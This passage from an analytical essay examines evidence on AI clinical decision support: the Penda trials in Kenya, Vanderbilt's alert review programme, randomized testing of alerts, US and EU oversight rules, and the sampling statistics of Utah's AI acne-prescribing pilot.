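A separate randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, followed patients more completely. It enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and again randomized the clinical officers. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

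Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but a modest one, of perhaps five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, is still possible.

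The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was ambitious for these clinics because most patients recover from everyday infections even if their treatment is imperfect. In the earlier study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits, but only about 4% of the patients who answered the phone were not feeling better. Preventing many of those errors might therefore have little effect on patients' health over two weeks.

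Some benefits would also take longer to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's heart and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult and says the child would otherwise "have just gone home". A missed heart defect might not have counted as a treatment failure within 14 days.

Patients' behaviour can make good care look worse. In the earlier study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received an inappropriate one. Some patients may have gone elsewhere because the clinician rightly refused them an antibiotic.

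The control group may also have benefited from the tool. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network and with a similar number of clinicians. If many clinicians took part in both, some in the new control group would already have spent 11 weeks learning from the alerts.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 284 cases.

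This is almost the reverse of the drug alerts in Seoul, where most alerts were wrong and reviewers approved 92.4% of the responses. Penda's clinicians usually rejected at least part of some good advice, which is under-trust. The trial had no campaign or rewards to promote the tool, so its clinicians had less encouragement to respond than those in the earlier study.

Better compliance would not necessarily have made patients healthier. NIHR Birmingham BRC's announcement of the results, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (June 2026), emphasized better decisions. Experts rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans more highly with the tool, though this may partly reflect better notes. The trial found no clear difference in whether clinicians used antibiotics and malaria drugs correctly, or in how they managed high blood pressure.

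The tool was at least cheap. It used about $0.04 of computing per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15.

### When the model improves

Qazi's trial with planted errors and both 2025 studies at Penda used GPT-4o, and Everett's trial used GPT-4. Developers have since released much stronger models, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time because newer models are likely to reason better. The trials are better evidence of how people respond to advice than of how good the advice would be today.

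Better models should make fewer errors, but those errors could be harder to notice, because clinicians may check less and the remaining errors may be the most convincing ones.

Patients could be safer overall with a stronger model even if clinicians over-trust it and catch a smaller share of its harmful advice. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 8% of visits and clinicians catch half of it, so 4% of patients are exposed to uncaught harmful advice. If a stronger model gives harmful advice in 1% of visits and clinicians catch only a tenth of it, 0.9% of patients are exposed, less than a quarter as many. Even if clinicians caught none of the stronger model's harmful advice, only 1% would be exposed.

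## Who reviews, changes and switches off an alert

Penda's staff watched clinicians use AI Consult during its rollout and corrected faults as they found them. A large hospital may have hundreds of alerts, and any of them can go out of date as treatment guidelines change. Someone has to notice and have the authority to change the alert or switch it off, as the University of Michigan did with Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020.

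### Reviewing alerts one by one

In early 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville had 419 alerts in its Epic records software. They appeared 488,425 times a week and interrupted someone's work 42,982 times. Clinicians accepted 1.5% of all alerts and 9.1% of the interruptive ones. McCoy, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, describe how the hospital then ran a programme called Clickbusters, in which staff volunteered to review alerts in ten steps:

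1. Read the alert's rules and see how it looks on the screen.
2. Check how often it appears and how often clinicians accept it.
3. Look up why earlier staff built or changed it.
4. Read a sample of cases where it appeared and the comments clinicians left when they overrode it, and ask the people who receive it most.
5. Compare it with current clinical evidence.
6. Decide whether to keep it and, if so, how to improve it.
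7. Discuss the change with clinical and technical leaders.
8. Make the change in a development copy of the software.
9. Test the new version and release it.
10. Monitor the results and share them.

The organizers sorted the alerts into 141 groups and gave each group a burden score to show volunteers where to start. The score was the number of times the group's alerts appeared plus ten times the number of interruptive overrides. Flu vaccination alerts, for example, scored 39,740 + (10 × 6,681) = 106,550, the 11th highest. Volunteers earned more points for alerts with a heavier burden or more complicated rules, and the winner of each round received a "golden mouse" trophy and a $250 gift card.

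The volunteers reviewed 84 alerts, modified 42 and switched off ten. One volunteer replaced a pop-up about high blood pressure in children with a marker beside the reading in the patient's chart. The volunteers left the other 32 alerts as they were, although the points could have tempted them to change alerts that were working well. Analysing an alert earned 4 of the 15 basic points, and the rest were for designing, building and evaluating a change.

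The organizers estimate that two rounds of the programme removed 71,227 alerts a week, which is 14.6% of the original weekly total. They report a 15.43% reduction because they added the percentages for the two rounds. A single alert about managing chronic illness, which a primary care physician had identified as unnecessary, accounted for 40,813 of the alerts removed. All the other changes together reduced the total by about 6%.

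McCoy and colleagues call these reductions "clicks busted", but 91% of Vanderbilt's alerts didn't interrupt anyone, so many of those removed may never have required a click. The paper doesn't report how much the number of interruptive alerts fell.

The first round also began in March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic was changing how many patients came in and why. The researchers adjusted for this using the alerts that nobody had modified. If those appeared 20% less often than before, they counted only 80% of the fall in the modified alerts. This works for an alert that someone switched off. But if a modified alert went from 1,000 appearances to 800, the same 20% fall as in the unmodified alerts, the modification had no effect, and the researchers would still attribute 160 fewer appearances to it (80% of 200). The total reduction for modified alerts may therefore be somewhat too high, although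 the figure for the large alert that the hospital switched off is unaffected.

The programme aimed partly to improve safety, but the paper reports no results for patients. It also doesn't report whether clinicians responded more appropriately to the remaining alerts, or even whether they accepted more of them. Clinicians clearly received fewer alerts, but it's unknown whether any of the ten retired alerts had been preventing harm.

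The procedure offers some protection against removing a useful alert. The burden score highlights the alerts that clinicians override most, which can include correct ones, like the dose warning in San Francisco. The reviewer then reads individual cases and checks the clinical evidence, which can show whether the clinicians or the alert was wrong.

These steps take time, however. The organizers spent about 120 hours preparing the programme, and volunteers spent from two hours to more than 20 each. Vanderbilt also had 70 staff trained to customize the records software, and many smaller hospitals lack such staff.

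Part of the search for improvements can be automated. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* describes a model that was trained on Vanderbilt clinicians' responses to alerts and used to suggest changes to the rules. The suggestions that experts approved would have eliminated 9.3% of alerts. Some matched changes that staff had already identified by hand, which is encouraging. But a model trained on clinicians' responses will also learn to suppress correct alerts that they habitually dismiss, so the experts' approval is important. Vanderbilt's staff still meet every month to review alerts with low acceptance rates.

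### Withholding an alert at random

Reviewers who ask clinicians about an alert will get useful complaints, but clinicians can't easily tell whether it helps. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, a clinician at Brigham and Women's Hospital said of the sepsis flag, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." The clinician may be right, but a doctor who examines a patient after seeing the flag doesn't know what would have happened without it, and may not remember that the flag was the reason for the examination.

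A hospital can test an alert by having its records software show it for some patients and withhold it for others, as Yale did with its kidney alert. *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 106 randomized trials of decision support, 96 of which tested alerts. Of the 106 trials, 55 randomized whole groups, such as wards or clinics, and 51 randomized individual patients or clinicians. Only 16 of those 51 reported using the records software to randomize.

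If the software randomizes patients, a clinician who sees the alert for one patient may remember its advice when treating the next, which makes the alert look less effective than it is. Randomizing whole wards largely avoids this but requires more patients for an equally precise result, because patients on the same ward tend to receive similar care.

The review shows that this kind of testing is feasible, but it covers research trials and gives no example of a hospital that routinely tests all its alerts this way. A hospital that did so could launch each new alert for a random half of its patients, compare the two halves after a few months, and then keep, change or drop the alert.

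How long this takes depends on what the hospital measures. It needs about 360 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that an alert raises the share who get a recommended test from 30% to 40%. It needs about 6,000 in each group, twice as many as in the first Yale trial, for the same chance of detecting that an alert lowers the share who die or get much sicker from 20% to 18%. Hospitals that use the same alert could reach that number sooner by pooling their results.

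This difference may help explain why 60 of the 106 trials used a main outcome that measured only what clinicians did. The other 46 included a measure of patients' health. Overall, 65 trials reported a positive result, though not necessarily a benefit to patients.

The trials also provide little information about how an alert performs over time. Only three of the 106 reported any continuing check on the software's performance, and four described errors it had made. Just 14 of the alert trials measured alert fatigue. Only six of the 106 mentioned the hospital's other decision support, which matters because clinicians may respond quite differently to a new alert if they already get a hundred others. Researchers may have monitored these things without reporting them, but a hospital that wants to copy a successful alert needs the information.

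An alert's effects can also fade. Chen and colleagues cite a diabetes tool that clinicians largely stopped using within a year of losing the incentives to use it. This is a reason to keep withholding an alert from a small random share of patients after the first trial ends, so the hospital would notice if the benefit disappeared.

Showing an alert to everyone when nobody knows whether it helps is an experiment without a control group. Some people will still object to a randomized trial that withholds a safety warning from patients who haven't agreed to it. In 50 of the 106 trials, the researchers had permission to proceed without consent. The ethics board stopped the Philadelphia trial because of the alert, not because some patients went without it. A hospital that randomizes still needs someone to check for harm during the trial, as that board did.

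### Rules that count on clinicians to notice errors

Governments have instead mostly given clinicians the information or the power to reject bad advice, as three sets of rules illustrate.

The US health department's HTI-1 rule of 2024 covers companies that want federal certification for their health-records software. Hospitals have a strong reason to buy certified software because some Medicare payments depend on it. Since January 2025, the software companies have had to let users see how the predictive tools they supply were built and tested. The information must cover the training data, intended use, known risks and any external validation. The rule sets no minimum accuracy for the tools. In December 2025, the department proposed removing the disclosure requirement as part of a wider cut to its certification rules.

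Such information might have prompted more hospitals to ask for outside tests before they adopted Epic's first sepsis model. It's most useful to the people who choose a hospital's software, who have time to read it and can refuse to buy. It's probably less useful to a doctor responding to a single alert. The dermatologists in the first section knew roughly how accurate their AI was, but they still rejected most of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes. If the requirement is removed, a hospital can ask for the same details in its contract, although a small hospital has little leverage over a supplier as large as Epic.

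The second set of rules determines which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a medical device. US law exempts decision support for health professionals if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for the advice and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in guidance it revised in January 2026. The revision made it easier for software that gives a single recommendation to avoid regulation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Bayesian Health's sepsis flag instead went through FDA clearance.

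The condition is about whether clinicians *can* review the basis for the advice. In the experiments with wrong advice, however, neither a drug reference nor heatmaps reliably helped people catch the errors. Software could therefore qualify for the exemption even if its users seldom catch its errors.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, which include AI in many medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust its output, and to disregard that output or stop the system.

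These duties don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act was originally due to apply them from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. There is therefore no hospital experience to show whether Article 14 reduces over-trust.

Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Planted errors misled the Australian students despite a warning to check the alerts, and the physicians in Pakistan despite their training in AI. Neither experiment had a group without the warning or training, so these measures may have helped somewhat. But a hospital can't assume that its staff will catch errors just because it has told them errors occur.

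The power to disregard or stop a system is easier to defend because it could help people like the nurse in San Francisco act on their doubts. But it protects patients only after someone notices a problem.

None of these three provisions requires anyone to count how many of the software's errors clinicians catch, so a hospital could comply with all three and still not know whether its clinicians provide any protection against those errors.

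### Utah's schedule for reducing review

A pilot in Utah requires doctors to check an AI's decisions, but less and less often. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* (2026), adults pay $4.99 for a subscription, answer questions about their health and upload photos of their face. The AI then analyses the photos and recommends a treatment from a list of topical treatments approved in advance.

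Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine, but it has relaxed its rules for Nolla for 12 months under an agreement that it says is not an endorsement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the AI causes. The office can also end an agreement at any time, according to its *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*.

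ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) sets out the stages:

- For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
- In the second stage, the AI issues prescriptions alone and a doctor reviews them afterwards, every day. This stage runs to about the 500th patient (some accounts have it covering 500 more).
- After that, a doctor reviews a sample of prescriptions once a week.

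In the first stage, a doctor who spots an error can stop it from reaching the patient. In the second, the patient may already have used the treatment for a day before the review. In the third, doctors will never see most errors unless the patient reports a problem, and the reviews are mainly used to estimate how often the AI is wrong.

How well they can do that depends on the number of prescriptions reviewed. If a share *r* of prescriptions is wrong and doctors review *n* of them at random, recognizing every error they see, then:

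chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If the doctors find no errors in *n* cases, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (at the usual 95% confidence level).

ASCO AI in Oncology doesn't give the size of Nolla's weekly sample. An older Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions, samples about 10% of renewals after its early stages, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If Nolla's AI issued 200 prescriptions a week and doctors checked the same share, they would review about 20 a week.

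| Prescriptions reviewed | Chance of finding an error if 1 in 100 is wrong | Chance of finding an error if 1 in 1,000 is wrong | Highest plausible error rate if doctors find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (one weekly sample) | 18% | 2% | 14% |
| 100 (first stage) | 63% | 10% | 3% |
| 500 (first two stages) | 99% | 39% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 (50 weekly samples) | Over 99% | 63% | 0.3% |

The first two stages would therefore probably detect an AI that was wrong once in 100 prescriptions, but could easily miss one that was wrong once in 1,000. A single weekly sample shows very little, but the samples become useful if someone combines them.

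Adding up samples from several weeks is less useful if the AI gets worse partway through, perhaps because the company updates it or different patients sign up. Suppose the error rate rises from 1% to 3%. Over four weeks, doctors would review 80 prescriptions and have a 91% chance of finding at least one error. But they would have had a 55% chance at the old rate, so they couldn't conclude from one error that the rate had risen. They would need larger samples or several more months.

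The risk may be acceptable for acne, because a poorly chosen cream will usually do limited harm and doctors can do more good by seeing other patients. Nolla also asks every patient to check in weekly and refers those who aren't improving to its clinicians, so the samples aren't the only way to find a mistake. The argument is weaker for medicines that can do serious harm, and Doctronic's pilot covers drugs for conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, but even if they find no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%.

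Accounts of the acne pilot describe each stage by the number of patients, and neither KSL nor ASCO AI in Oncology mentions an error rate that would stop the schedule or send it back a stage. If the schedule advanced only when the reviews had ruled out an error rate above a chosen limit, the amount of human checking would depend on the AI's performance. The state receives monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes, so it could step in, but the pilot has no comparison group of patients who saw a doctor.

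Utah can't settle whether the software is a medical device that needs FDA review. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised that question with ASCO AI in Oncology and said that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. The exemption for decision support seems unlikely to apply, because it covers software that advises health professionals, and from the second stage on no professional sees the advice before the patient gets the prescription.

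In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the renewal pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the state declined to suspend the pilot, saying it was "operating safely at the standard of care". The state also noted that licensed physicians were overseeing the current phase, which is somewhat reassuring about that phase but less so about later ones, when physicians will review only a sample.

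Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that such pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous". The description is accurate, but continuous review isn't necessarily better. A doctor who approves hundreds of AI prescriptions in a row, nearly all of them fine, may stop checking them closely. Fewer but more careful reviews could find more errors.

### Checking the reviewers

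The table assumes that doctors recognize every error they review. If they recognize only half, the plausible limits double, so 500 reviews in which they found no error would rule out only rates above about 1.2%. Given the evidence in the previous sections, doctors will probably miss some errors, because they see the AI's recommendation before forming their own view.

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier real cases. If they saw the recommendation before making their own decision, some of that agreement may reflect automation bias. Even at face value, the figure allows for disagreement in up to four of every 100 cases, although two competent doctors might disagree about an acne cream that often.

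One way to measure how many errors reviewers catch is to add some prescriptions that experts know to be wrong to the pile, without telling the reviewers which ones. None of these would go to a patient. Then:

estimated error rate = share of real prescriptions that reviewers mark as wrong ÷ share of planted errors that they catch

Suppose reviewers mark 5 of 500 real prescriptions as wrong (1%) and catch 25 of 50 planted errors (50%). If the five they marked really were wrong, the best estimate of the AI's true error rate is 2%. This estimate will be too low if planted errors are easier to spot than the AI's own mistakes, as they may well be.

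Hospitals could use the same method on the nurses who screen deterioration alerts or the doctors who read mammograms with AI. A simpler check is to have a second doctor choose a treatment from the same photos and answers without seeing the AI's choice. Utah's agreement would allow something like this, because it lets Nolla share data with outside auditors for "statistical validation" with patients' identities removed. Facial photos are hard to make anonymous, so Nolla's own doctors might have to do the blind reading, and the auditors would compare their choices with the AI's.
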